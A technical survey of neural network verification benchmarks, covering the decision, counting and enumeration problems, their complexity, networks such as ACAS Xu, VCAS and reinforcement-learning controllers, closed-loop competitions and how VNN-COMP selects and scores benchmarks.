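# Benchmarks for neural network verification and the scalability claims of approximate verifiers

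## Deciding, counting and enumerating: three questions for a verifier

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves on a whole set of inputs. It belongs to formal methods, the part of computer science that proves programs and circuits correct, and researchers apply it mostly to networks that control aircraft, vehicles and robots or that classify images. Testing cannot replace it, because a test checks one input vector and the set of admissible inputs is usually infinite. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives this as the reason for wanting a proof. Researchers compare tools on benchmarks, which are sets of related instances. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has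 used such benchmarks every year since 2020.

Most verifiers decide whether a network can break a property. A smaller group of methods estimates how much of the input set breaks the property, or lists the safe regions. Researchers don't expect an efficient exact algorithm for either task, so these methods approximate, and their developers describe the approximations as scalable and tight.

### A toy network and its property

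A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's values by learned weights, adds up the results, and applies an activation function to the sum. The most common activation function in the verification literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron is therefore either active or inactive, and it is linear in each state.

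*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) uses a network small enough to follow by hand, with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output. On the input (1, 0), the weighted sums at the hidden neurons are 5 and −1. ReLU turns these into 5 and 0, and the output is −5.

A property consists of a precondition, which defines the allowed inputs, and a postcondition, which the output must satisfy. For the toy network, the precondition requires both inputs to be between 0 and 1, so the allowed inputs fill a unit square. The postcondition requires an output of at least 0. The input (1, 0) is in the square but gives a negative output, so it violates the property.

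### The three problems

The decision problem is whether any violation exists. A verifier receives a network N, a precondition P and a condition Q on the output, and looks for an input x such that P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold. Q is normally the negation of the wanted behaviour (here, "the output is below 0"), so an input that satisfies both conditions is a violation. SAT, for satisfiable, means that a violation exists, and the tool returns one as a counterexample. UNSAT means that the property holds for every input that satisfies P. In *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing*, Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2023) write Q for the wanted behaviour and search for its negation, but SAT and UNSAT keep their meanings.

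A verifier is sound if it never declares something safe that contains a violation, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine. A verifier that returns "unknown" every time is sound but nearly useless.

The counting problem, which Marzari and colleagues named #DNN-Verification, asks how many violations there are. Write Γ for the set of all x that satisfy both P(x) and Q(N(x)). The answer is the size of Γ, and the more convenient form is the violation rate:

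violation rate = |Γ| / |{x : P(x)}|

The safe rate is one minus this number. When inputs are continuous, both sets normally contain infinitely many points, so "size" must mean either volume or the number of points on a grid of fixed resolution.

The enumeration problem is to find where the points are. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, call it AllDNN-Verification and define the answer as the set of all safe points, adding that the unsafe version works the same way. They use the symbol Γ for the safe set, but in the counting paper it denotes the set of violations. To avoid confusion, we can state the problem neutrally as finding every allowed input that the network maps into a given set Y of outputs. These inputs form the preimage of Y, and much of the work on enumeration is published under the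 name preimage computation.

An UNSAT answer means that the count of violations is zero, so there is nothing left to count. A SAT answer shows only that at least one violation exists. A decision verifier therefore gives the same verdict for a network that fails a property in a sliver around a single counterexample and for one that fails it over half of its inputs. A count distinguishes the two, so engineers can use it to rank candidate networks, and a training procedure can try to reduce it. It also gives the probability of an unsafe output, provided that all inputs in the set are equally likely. The inputs a controller meets in operation are rarely uniformly distributed, and Boetius and colleagues treat counting as one case of a broader problem in which the inputs may follow other distributions.

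Some uses also require the locations of the unsafe regions. A shield, which overrides the network's action in dangerous situations, can use a list of these regions, and developers can retrain the network on inputs drawn from them. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) applies enumeration to the training of safety certificates. A safety certificate is a function on the states of a control system that, if it meets certain conditions everywhere, proves that the system can stay out of danger. The training loop searches for whole regions where a learned certificate fails, rather than the individual failing points that an ordinary attack would find, and aims to reduce the number of rounds of training and checking.

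### Exact counting by splitting

A sound and complete decision verifier is enough to build an exact counter. The method of Marzari and colleagues uses the verifier to check whether a box of inputs contains a violation and whether it contains a safe point. If there is no violation, the whole box is safe. If there is no safe point, the whole box violates the property. If the box contains both, the method cuts it into two equal halves and repeats both checks on each.

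On the toy network, the first box is the unit square. It contains both a violation, (1, 0), and safe points, so the procedure keeps splitting until every box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The violation count is the sum of the sizes of the unsafe boxes. With a grid step of 0.01, each input can take 101 values, so the square has 101 × 101 = 10,201 points. Of these, 8,951 violate the property and 1,250 are safe, a violation rate of 87.7%. Keeping the unsafe boxes as well as their sizes also solves the enumeration problem.

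The grid is needed because, on a continuous domain, splitting would never finish where the border between safe and unsafe inputs runs at an angle to the axes. Some box always straddles such a border, however small the boxes become, so an implementation has to stop at some resolution.

A counter must make one or two calls to a decision verifier for every box, whereas a decision verifier can stop at the first counterexample. On one property of ACAS Xu, a family of five-input networks for aircraft collision avoidance, the decision verifier α,β-CROWN needed about 8 seconds for each of three networks with violations, and 74 and 85 seconds for two without any. For three other networks that violate the property, Marzari and colleagues obtained exact counts only after 4.5 to 12.5 hours, with a graphics processor checking many boxes at once. Their simpler counter, which had looser bounds and no such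 parallelism, had not finished after 24 hours. To explain the growth, they imagine splitting each of five inputs twelve times, which they calculate would give 5 × 2¹² boxes and take about 28 hours at five seconds a box. That count is too low, because halving each of five axes twelve times produces 2⁶⁰ boxes if no box is settled early.

### Why nobody expects a fast exact method

The decision problem is NP-complete: checking a proposed solution is easy, but no known algorithm finds one efficiently in all cases, and a fast algorithm for this problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class NP. The proof goes through 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula made of clauses with three terms each. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, work through the formula

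(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃).

A 3-SAT formula with three clauses can be turned into a network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Small groups of neurons, called gadgets, compute the logical operations. The gadget for negation computes 1 − x. The gadget for a clause with terms a, b and c computes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if at least one term is 1 and 0 if none is. A last neuron adds the values of the three clauses. The sum is 3 exactly when the input encodes a satisfying assignment, so a verifier that could quickly tell whether the output ever reaches 3 could quickly solve 3-SAT.

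The construction also preserves the number of solutions, because each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one input of the network and vice versa. The formula above has 16 possible assignments. Each clause rules out two of them, with no overlap, which leaves ten, and the network has ten inputs with output 3. Counting the solutions of 3-SAT is complete for the class #P ("sharp P"), the counting counterpart of NP, and Marzari and colleagues conclude that #DNN-Verification is #P-complete as well. They needed the one-to-one match because the counting version of an NP-complete problem is not automatically #P-complete.

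Their proof assumes inputs of exactly 0 or 1, though they note that a finer discretisation would also work. Real networks also accept fractions, and the original 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues had a gap in handling them. It used an extra gadget to reject inputs far from 0 and 1, but Sälzer and Lange found that the gadget rejects nothing between 0 and 1. They replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which equals zero only when x is 0 or 1. When the postcondition also requires this expression to be zero, the match between assignments and inputs holds for real-valued inputs too.

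Enumeration is at least as hard as counting, because anyone with an exact list of disjoint regions can add up their sizes. Approximation does not remove all the difficulty. As Marzari and colleagues note in the enumeration paper, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the safe set's size within a constant factor unless P = NP. Such an estimate would reveal whether the size is zero, which is the decision problem. Random sampling can estimate the size to within a few percentage points, which is a much weaker requirement.

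All of this concerns the worst case. The ten solutions in the example are isolated points with no volume, and on a grid with step 0.01 they would make up about one point in ten million. The solution sets of trained networks need not look like this. Boetius and colleagues point out that only experiments can show which problems are solvable in practice, because the hardness result does not determine this.

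### Bounds, and two ways to split

Practical verifiers usually compute bounds that are certain to enclose a network's outputs on a box, rather than the exact range. The simplest technique, interval arithmetic, passes a lower and an upper limit through the network one operation at a time. It is fast, but its bounds are loose because it does not track when two quantities depend on the same input. For example, x − x is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1 interval arithmetic returns the range from −1 to 1. Loose bounds cause false alarms. As *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains, an enclosure that includes forbidden outputs does not prove that the network ever produces one.

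Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem into parts. If the bounds on a part settle it, the verifier closes that part. Otherwise, it divides the part and computes new bounds on the smaller pieces, which are tighter. For x between 0 and 0.5, the same calculation on x − x returns −0.5 to 0.5, half the error.

A verifier can split on inputs or on neurons. An input split halves the range of one input. It works with any activation function, but a box with many free inputs needs a great many cuts. In the experiments in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), input splitting was highly effective on small problems with few inputs. A neuron split treats the active and inactive cases of one ReLU separately. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function plus a constant, which is easy to check. The drawback, as *Learning to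 Split* (2025) explains, is that N such neurons allow up to 2^N combinations, though good bounds eliminate most of them early. According to *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), leading tools for ReLU networks with high-dimensional inputs split on neurons.

Counting methods cannot easily split on neurons as decision verifiers do. The volume of a box is the product of its side lengths, but a neuron split cuts the input set along a slanted surface, and several such cuts leave irregular polytopes whose volume is hard to compute. Boetius and colleagues identify this as the obstacle to using neuron splits in their own method, which splits on inputs. Because neuron splitting is behind much of the recent progress on large networks in the decision problem, a decision verifier's success on a large image classifier is little evidence of how well counting would work on the same network.

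### Sound bounds and probabilistic ones

An approximate verifier can offer one of two kinds of guarantee. The algorithm of Boetius and colleagues gives sound bounds on the violation rate, starting at 0 and 100%. It divides the input set into boxes. Each box it proves unsafe raises the lower bound by the size of the box, and each box it proves safe lowers the upper bound by the same measure. The gap between the bounds is the share of the input set that is still undecided. On one of the aircraft networks, where the exact rate is 1.43%, the bounds were 0.17% and 2.92% after ten seconds and 1.12% and 1.75% after an hour. The bounds are certain to hold whenever the user stops the algorithm.

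A probabilistic guarantee holds with a stated confidence over the method's own random samples. Marzari and colleagues give an example of how an estimate without one can mislead. They drew a million random inputs for a small three-input network, found no violations and estimated the violation rate at 0%. An exact count gave 0.00012%. At that rate, a million draws contain 1.2 violations on average, and about three runs in ten contain none. The sample did support the weaker claim, with 99.9% confidence, that the rate is below 0.0007%, which was true but falls far short of a proof of safety. Similarly, when safe regions are enumerated by sampling, a listed region may still contain violations.

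For either kind of method, an estimate is "tight" if it is close to the true violation rate or the true safe set. Judging this requires the true value, which exact counting supplies only for small problems. A method is "scalable" only with respect to something that grows from one instance to the next, and the number of neurons, the number of inputs free to vary and the irregularity of the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs need not grow together. This raises the question of what a benchmark must contain for either term to be meaningful.

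## The networks and properties on which enumeration is tested

Researchers who count or enumerate violations test their methods on a small set of networks, most of which have fewer than ten inputs. Some come from aviation, some from robotics or simple control tasks, and a few were made only for testing. How much a good result proves depends on what share of the input set violates the property and whether anyone knows the exact answer.

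### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, traditionally finds its advisories in a lookup table that uses a lot of memory. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes 45 ReLU networks that engineers developed to approximate the table and reduce memory use and lookup time. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). The two numbers in a network's name, such as 3_3, stand for these two quantities.

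The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. These feed six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", which calls for no manoeuvre, and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

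Guy Katz and colleagues defined ten properties for these networks in 2017. The competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and each of the other six on one network, for a total of 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 instances. Work on counting and enumeration mostly uses properties 2 and 3.

Property 2 applies when the intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft carrying the system. It requires that "clear of conflict" never receive the highest score. The network chooses the option with the lowest score, so a violation means that it ranks "clear of conflict" as the worst of the five options and issues a turn instead. Property 3 applies when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. It requires that "clear of conflict" never receive the lowest score, so a violation means that the network advises no manoeuvre. Researchers count both violations as unsafe, but a violation of property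 3 could plainly contribute to a collision, whereas a violation of property 2 looks more like a false alarm.

Property 2 suits counting and enumeration because most of the networks fail it on part of the input set and satisfy it on the rest, so there is a boundary to find. In their enumeration paper, Marzari and colleagues tested 32 networks that fail the property and estimated violation rates of 0.15% to 2.8%, using a million random inputs for each network. A program that declared the entire input set safe would therefore cover all of the safe region and be wrong about less than 3% of what it returned. High coverage on property 2 is easy to get, but keeping the few violations out of the regions listed as safe is harder.

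Property 3 instead serves as a check on false alarms. It holds on most of the networks, so the correct answer is usually that the whole input set is safe and the violation rate is zero. This is a weak check for methods that rely on sampling. The enumeration method of Marzari and colleagues draws random inputs from a box and declares the box safe if none of them violates the property, so it cannot be wrong on a network without violations. It returned the entire input set as a single region for each of the three networks with published results on property 3.

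### Which networks satisfy the two properties

Published accounts of the correct answers contradict each other in two places, one of which concerns network 3_3. In the counting paper, Marzari and colleagues listed 3_3 among 34 networks that fail property 2, but in the same appendix they reported that α,β-CROWN had proved the property for it. The proof is correct. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) reports an exact analysis that took almost seven hours on 3_3 and also found it safe, while a faster over-approximation raised a false alarm. In the enumeration paper, Marzari and colleagues also treat 3_3 as safe, having confirmed it with another verifier, VeriNet. Removing 3_3 leaves 33 networks on the original list.

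The intervals in the counting paper make the error easy to understand. The method placed the violation rate between 0% and 2.54% for 3_3, and between 0% and 2.50% for 3_2, which fails according to the exact analysis. Nobody could tell from these two intervals which network is safe.

The other contradiction is about whether property 3 holds for all 45 networks. Marzari and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it does, but in the enumeration paper, Marzari and colleagues wrote that it holds for most of them, citing the results of the 2021 competition. Later competition results support the weaker statement. In *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), tools returned SAT on instances 97 and 98 of the ACAS Xu benchmark. Each of the first four properties has 45 instances, so if the list is ordered by property, both instances test property 3, which covers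 roughly instances 91 to 135.

*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* provides independent evidence. Its method searches one by one through the regions on which a network is linear. For property 3, it identified the violating networks in the first region it searched. For property 2, it needed up to 10,000 regions to identify most of the failing networks, which fits the small violation rates. Property 3 therefore holds on most of the 45 networks and fails on a few, so anyone who uses it as a test with a known answer has to select the networks first, as Marzari and colleagues did in the enumeration paper.

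### Random networks and mapless navigation

Marzari and colleagues generated seven networks from random seeds for a test that an exact counter could finish. Three have two inputs, three have five and one has ten. All have two hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons and a single output. Each input ranges from 0 to 1, and the property concerns whether the output is strictly positive. The last number in each network's name is close to its violation rate in per cent. For example, Model_2_56 has two inputs and a rate of 55.22%.

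Unlike ACAS Xu, these networks have violation rates from roughly 10% to 95%, so a method cannot do well by calling everything safe. Exact counts exist only for the three networks with two inputs, because the exact counter timed out on the others. Accuracy can therefore be checked on those three, but for the networks with five or ten inputs, only the width of the estimated interval can be reported. The networks are also random and not trained for any task, so the boundary between their positive and negative outputs may look quite unlike the one in a trained controller.

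The mapless navigation networks do have a task, which is to steer a robot that has no map. Marzari and colleagues tested three of them, trained by deep reinforcement learning, a form of learning by trial and reward. Each has 22 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons and five outputs, one for each action the robot can take. The precondition describes a potentially dangerous situation, such as an obstacle in front of the robot, and the postcondition forbids the action that would be unsafe there.

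According to the paper's sampling estimates, the first network chooses the forbidden action on 32% of the input set and the third on 44%. The second never does, which VeriNet confirmed. No other controller in these tests has as many inputs, and the results for the two failing networks can be checked only against the estimate from a million random inputs. Agreement with that estimate shows that the listed regions have about the right total size, but not that they are in the right places, since a list could leave out one safe area and wrongly include an unsafe one of the same size.

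### VCAS and three learned controllers

Work on preimages has its own set of tests. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) assembled most of it, and *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) adopted it. In these tests, the output set usually represents an action, though not necessarily the right one.

VCAS, which Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer introduced in 2019, is a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. The version in *PREMAP* consists of nine networks, each with four inputs, one hidden layer of 21 neurons, and nine outputs. The inputs are the relative altitude of the two aircraft, the climb rate of each, and the time until they lose horizontal separation. The test fixes the intruder's climb rate at 30, so only three inputs vary. The target is the set of inputs for which "clear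 of conflict" scores highest, because VCAS chooses the advisory with the highest score, unlike ACAS Xu, which chooses the one with the lowest.

These networks are small enough for an exact method to list every region, using 131 polytopes per network on average, so approximate methods can be checked against a complete answer. Zhang and colleagues also use an even smaller test, in which a network with two inputs and 20 hidden neurons decides which of four parking lots a point belongs to. Each lot is a single square, but the exact preimages consist of 7 to 20 polytopes, so some of the complexity that an enumerator has to describe comes from the network rather than the task.

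The other three tests are controllers from reinforcement learning, which Zhang and colleagues took from the 2022 competition:

- Cartpole is the task of balancing a pole on a cart. The inputs are the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole, and the network has two outputs, push left and push right. The test asks for all the inputs that lead to a push to the left.
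- Lunar Lander is the task of setting a spacecraft down on a landing pad. Its eight inputs describe the craft's position, velocity, angle and rate of rotation, and whether each of its two legs touches the ground. The target action is to fire the main engine.
- Dubins Rejoin is the task of guiding an aircraft into formation with a leader. The eight inputs give the position, heading and velocity of both aircraft. The eight outputs form two groups of four, one for the rudder and one for the throttle, and the controller takes the highest-scoring option in each group. The target is the set of inputs for which it takes the first option in both.

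Dubins Rejoin is the hardest of the three, partly because its hidden layers are larger and partly because its target requires six comparisons to hold at once, while Cartpole's requires a single comparison of two outputs. Zhang and colleagues also vary the difficulty within each task by widening the range of one input. For Cartpole, they widen the range of the pole's angular velocity from [−2, −1] to [−2, −0.5] to [−2, 0], and the number of polytopes needed for about 75% coverage rises from 25 to 42 to 66.

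| Test | Networks | Inputs | Hidden layers | Condition on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 45 | 5 | 6 of 50 neurons | Property 2: "clear of conflict" does not score highest; property 3: it does not score lowest |
| Random networks | 7 | 2, 5 or 10 | 2 of 32 | Sign of the single output |
| Mapless navigation | 3 | 22 | 2 of 64 | The unsafe action is not chosen |
| VCAS | 9 | 4, one of them fixed | 1 of 21 | "Clear of conflict" scores highest |
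| Cartpole | 1 | 4 | 2 of 64 | Push left |
| Lunar Lander | 1 | 8 | 2 of 64 | Fire the main engine |
| Dubins Rejoin | 1 | 8 | 2 of 256 | First option for both rudder and throttle |

A good result on the three controllers means that a method can describe most of an action's preimage with few regions. It is little evidence of safety unless someone has chosen the input box so that the action is clearly right. Zhang and colleagues did this for VCAS in a separate experiment, where the aircraft carrying the system climbs while the intruder, below it, descends. The correct advisory is "clear of conflict", and they proved that the network gives it on at least 90% of the inputs.

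The choice of box also matters because volume counts every point in the box equally. In the main Lunar Lander test, the craft may be well above the pad and falling fast while both contact indicators are between 0.9 and 1, as though the legs were on the ground. A real lander would rarely be in such a state. Coverage of 75% on this box is a fair measure of the method but a poor guide to how the controller behaves in flight.

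### The dispute over image benchmarks

All of these networks are tiny compared with an image classifier. A picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, each of which is an input. Marzari and colleagues left MNIST and the colour-image collection CIFAR out of their 2026 experiments. They argued that a region of Cartpole's input space describes positions and speeds, which an engineer can interpret and act on, while a region of pixel space has no such interpretation and is less useful for safety analysis. They also argued that images would be even harder for existing methods, which already struggle with Dubins Rejoin, without adding insight.

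The argument about meaning is strong when people will read the regions or build a fallback rule from them, but weaker when only the regions' total size matters. Zhang and colleagues took a digit classifier with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, let every pixel of an image change by up to a fixed amount, and looked for the part of this perturbation set on which the classifier is certain to stay correct. The combined volume of the resulting polytopes is informative even if nobody reads them. When the permitted change was 0.04, α,β-CROWN could not determine within its time limit whether the classifier was robust. *PREMAP* returned two polytopes on which the answer is guaranteed to be correct, and sampling suggested that together they cover the whole set.

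Whether Dubins Rejoin counts as difficult for *PREMAP* depends on the coverage target. In the 2026 comparison, *PREMAP* covered 78.7% of the preimage with 1,002 polytopes, short of the 90% target. Zhang and colleagues had set a 75% target for the same input box, and their method reached it with 677 polytopes. They also limited it to 1,000 refinement steps. If the later comparison kept that limit, the limit alone could explain why *PREMAP* stopped at 78.7%.

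The image results also do not entirely follow the trend from the smaller tasks. With a permitted change of 0.07 per pixel, Zhang and colleagues reached 75.6% coverage with 40 polytopes, fewer than they needed for the widest Cartpole box. At 0.09, they reached 75.1% with 563 polytopes. Increasing the permitted change from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies the volume of the input set by (7/6)⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵². The method remains practical because it splits on neurons instead of pixels and estimates volumes by sampling.

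It also fails on images. When the 16 pixels in a 4 × 4 patch at the centre of the image could take any value and the rest stayed fixed, coverage reached only 42.7%, even with 678 polytopes. This was harder than letting all 784 pixels vary over a narrow range. Tests on Cartpole or Dubins Rejoin could not have revealed this, so images do add insight, at least about methods that can split on neurons.

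Image benchmarks could also test the method that Marzari and colleagues propose. It builds its boxes from decision trees of depth five, so each box can restrict at most five inputs. Their own scaling experiment stops at 30 synthetic inputs, and without tests on images it remains an open question whether such boxes can describe anything useful in a space of 784 pixels. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and Kwiatkowska, 2025) continues the line of work behind *PREMAP*. Marzari and colleagues cite it among the sound methods but do not include it in their comparison.

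### One decision or a whole flight

Every property described so far is open-loop, meaning that it concerns a network's output for a single input. A controller works in a closed loop, where its output moves the aircraft or robot and that movement changes the next input. Open-loop properties do not capture whether the system ever reaches the inputs on which the network chooses a poor action, or whether a series of acceptable actions together ends badly.

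A separate yearly competition, ARCH-COMP, covers closed-loop behaviour. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe its category for neural network controllers as complementary to VNN-COMP, which focuses on open-loop properties. Each benchmark combines a network with equations for the system it controls. The tools must show that every trajectory from a given set of starting states avoids a danger zone, or reaches a goal, within a time limit.

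One of the twelve benchmarks is a closed-loop version of the vertical collision-avoidance system. Its networks have three inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons, and they differ from the similarly named networks in *PREMAP*. Once a second, one of nine networks issues an advisory, and the pilot responds with an acceleration from a permitted set. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above the intruder, descending at one of four speeds from 19.5 to 28.5 feet per second. For ten seconds, it must stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder.

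Whether the aircraft is safe depends on the pilot's choice of acceleration as well as on the network. CORA, one of the four participating tools, proved the aircraft safe at 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second when the pilot always chose the middle acceleration, but only at 19.5 when the pilot always chose the worst permitted one. It found violations in all the other cases.

At the highest speed, the equations show that no advisory from the network could have prevented entry into the danger zone. Let h be the intruder's altitude relative to the aircraft, v the aircraft's climb rate and a its acceleration. Over one second, h changes to h − v − a/2 and v changes to v + a. The most favourable start is h = −133 with v = −28.5, and the strongest upward acceleration that any advisory permits is a third of gravity, about 10.7 feet per second squared. With that acceleration, h is −109.9 and v is −17.8 after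 one second. After two seconds, h is −97.5, which is inside the danger zone. A list of all the inputs that lead to a given advisory would not reveal the pilot's influence or that no advisory could avoid the danger zone from this starting position.

The ARCH-COMP version of CartPole shows the same gap. The open-loop test is to find where a network pushes left. The closed-loop benchmark requires the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity to stay within 0.001 of zero from the eighth second to the tenth. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA could prove this only after they reduced each side of the box of starting states to 40% of its length. With four state variables, that leaves 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the original volume. A navigation benchmark requires a robot to stay clear of an obstacle for six seconds and then arrive at its goal, whereas the mapless navigation property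 covers only whether the network picks a forbidden action at one moment.

Preimages can still contribute to closed-loop analysis. Zhang and colleagues point to backward reachability, which means finding all the states from which a system can enter a given region within a fixed time. This requires working backwards through both the controller and the equations of motion, and the step through the controller is a preimage computation.

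## How competition benchmarks are chosen and scored

Researchers who count or enumerate violations use decision verifiers, results and test cases from VNN-COMP. An exact counter calls a decision verifier for every box, and Marzari and colleagues relied on the 2021 results to describe property 3 of ACAS Xu. Zhang and colleagues took the Cartpole, Lunar Lander and Dubins Rejoin controllers from the competition as test cases. The competition's rules therefore affect research on counting and enumerating violations, although the competition does not include those tasks.

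In VNN-COMP, tools only have to decide whether a property holds. NNV, a 2026 entrant from Vanderbilt University, can also construct the complete set of inputs that violate a property, according to its developers' description in the report by Ladner and colleagues. This earns no extra points, because a single valid counterexample earns full points.

### How a benchmark enters the competition

A proposer supplies the networks, the properties and a time limit for each instance. The limits for a benchmark may total at most six hours, so a proposer can ask for six instances of an hour each or a hundred of 3.6 minutes. ACAS Xu has 186 instances, which leaves 116 seconds for each. The safeNLP benchmark, which covers sentence classification, has 1,080 instances of 20 seconds. The organisers did not enforce the cap strictly in 2026, when two benchmarks had budgets of 11.5 and 15 hours.

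"Unsolved" therefore means unsolved within a time limit that depends partly on how many instances the proposer chose to include. These limits would also rule out exact counting. The exact counts for ACAS Xu described earlier took between 4.5 and 12.5 hours per network, so the time budget for all 186 decisions would have covered at most one count.

Each team chooses one of several rented machines that cost the same. One has 64 processor cores and no graphics processor, and the others have a graphics processor and fewer cores. The organisers run every tool themselves and adjust the time limits for each tool's startup time.

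A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. If fewer than half do, but at least one, it enters the extended track, which is ranked separately. In 2026, the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the extended track had six with 245. Every proposed benchmark received at least one vote that year, so none was excluded.

Teams have a reason to vote for benchmarks that their own tools can handle, and many teams also propose benchmarks. At least 13 of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track came from people who had entered a tool, and seven of those came from the team behind α,β-CROWN, the overall winner. Even so, the results don't show that teams had an advantage on benchmarks they proposed. α,β-CROWN had the top score on 21 of the 24 benchmarks, and its team had proposed the other three.

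### Points, penalties and normalisation

A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof that the property holds or a valid counterexample. A wrong answer loses 150 points. A timeout, a crash or the answer "unknown" earns nothing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the organisers dropped a time bonus the previous year, so speed within the time limit no longer affects the score.

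The benchmark score is the tool's points divided by the highest points any tool achieved on that benchmark, times 100. A negative total counts as zero. The overall score is the sum over all benchmarks. Selected results for ACAS Xu in 2026 show how this works:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck (each) | 139 | 47 | 0 | 1,860 | 100.0 |
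| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 0 | 1,830 | 98.4 |
| NNV | 130 | 47 | 0 | 1,770 | 95.2 |
| nnenum | 139 | 44 | 1 | 1,680 | 90.3 |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 0 | 920 | 49.5 |

NeuralSAT and nnenum each solved 183 instances, worth 1,830 points. nnenum also gave one wrong answer, which reduced its total to 1,680, or 90.3% of 1,860. It finished behind NNV, which solved six fewer instances but gave no wrong answers.

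The penalty discourages guessing. If a tool is right with probability p, an answer is worth 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 93.75%. This assumes that the organisers can recognise a wrong answer, but they usually don't know the right one in advance. When tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation must support it with a valid counterexample. A false claim of safety therefore loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample.

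Penalties for incorrect answers can outweigh many correct ones. On safeNLP, NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 instances, but the organisers counted 86 other answers as incorrect. Its total was 9,630 − 12,900 = −3,270 points, so its benchmark score was zero. Without those penalties it would have scored 89.2 there and finished third overall instead of fourth. Agate, a newcomer, scored zero overall, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. A low score can therefore reflect a fault in the submitted software more than a weakness in the underlying method.

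Normalisation gives every benchmark the same weight, however many instances it has. For a tool with no penalties, solving one more instance adds about 8.3 points on cersyve, a benchmark of safety certificates with 12 instances, and about 0.09 points on safeNLP. Equal weighting stops large benchmarks from dominating, but it also means a few instances can decide a ranking. α,β-CROWN beat Vibecheck by 65.4 points overall, 2,344.0 to 2,278.6. On a traffic-sign benchmark, it solved 36 instances and Vibecheck solved 22, and the 14 extra instances account for 38.9 points of the difference.

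A tool can score 100 without solving every instance, because the score means only that no other tool earned more points. α,β-CROWN scored 100 on CIFAR-100 after solving 160 of 200 instances.

### How filtering changes the meaning of "solved"

Three of the image benchmarks deliberately exclude easy instances. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are collections of small photographs in 100 and 200 classes. The ViT benchmark uses vision transformers, a more complicated type of network, on the ten-class collection CIFAR-10. In each instance, a tool must determine whether the network keeps its answer when every pixel may change by a small fixed amount, a property called local robustness.

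For CIFAR-100, the proposers drew images at random and discarded those on which CROWN could prove robustness. CROWN bounds the network's outputs with linear functions of its inputs in one calculation, without splitting the problem into subproblems. The proposers kept some instances with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to expose false claims of safety. They treated TinyImageNet similarly.

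The ViT benchmark's proposers also removed images for which they found a counterexample using projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most changes the network's answer while staying within the permitted range. They ran 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points. The remaining instances are those that neither simple bounds nor this attack could resolve.

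If a benchmark filters out images that simple bounds or an attack can settle, its solved percentage covers only the images that remain. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 images correctly, simple bounds prove robustness on 500 of them, and an attack succeeds on 300. A tool that solves 123 of the remaining 200 would score 61.5%, although the bounds, the attack and the tool together settle 923 of the 1,000. If the filters had removed only 50 of 250 images, the same score would correspond to 173 of 250 settled, or 69.2%.

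Selecting instances for difficulty can have a large effect on the share solved, even without a strict filter. On a set of image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN settled 95% of 60,000 instances within 1,000 seconds each. The proposer picked 60 of those instances to cover a range of difficulty, and α,β-CROWN solved 63% of them under the competition's tighter limits.

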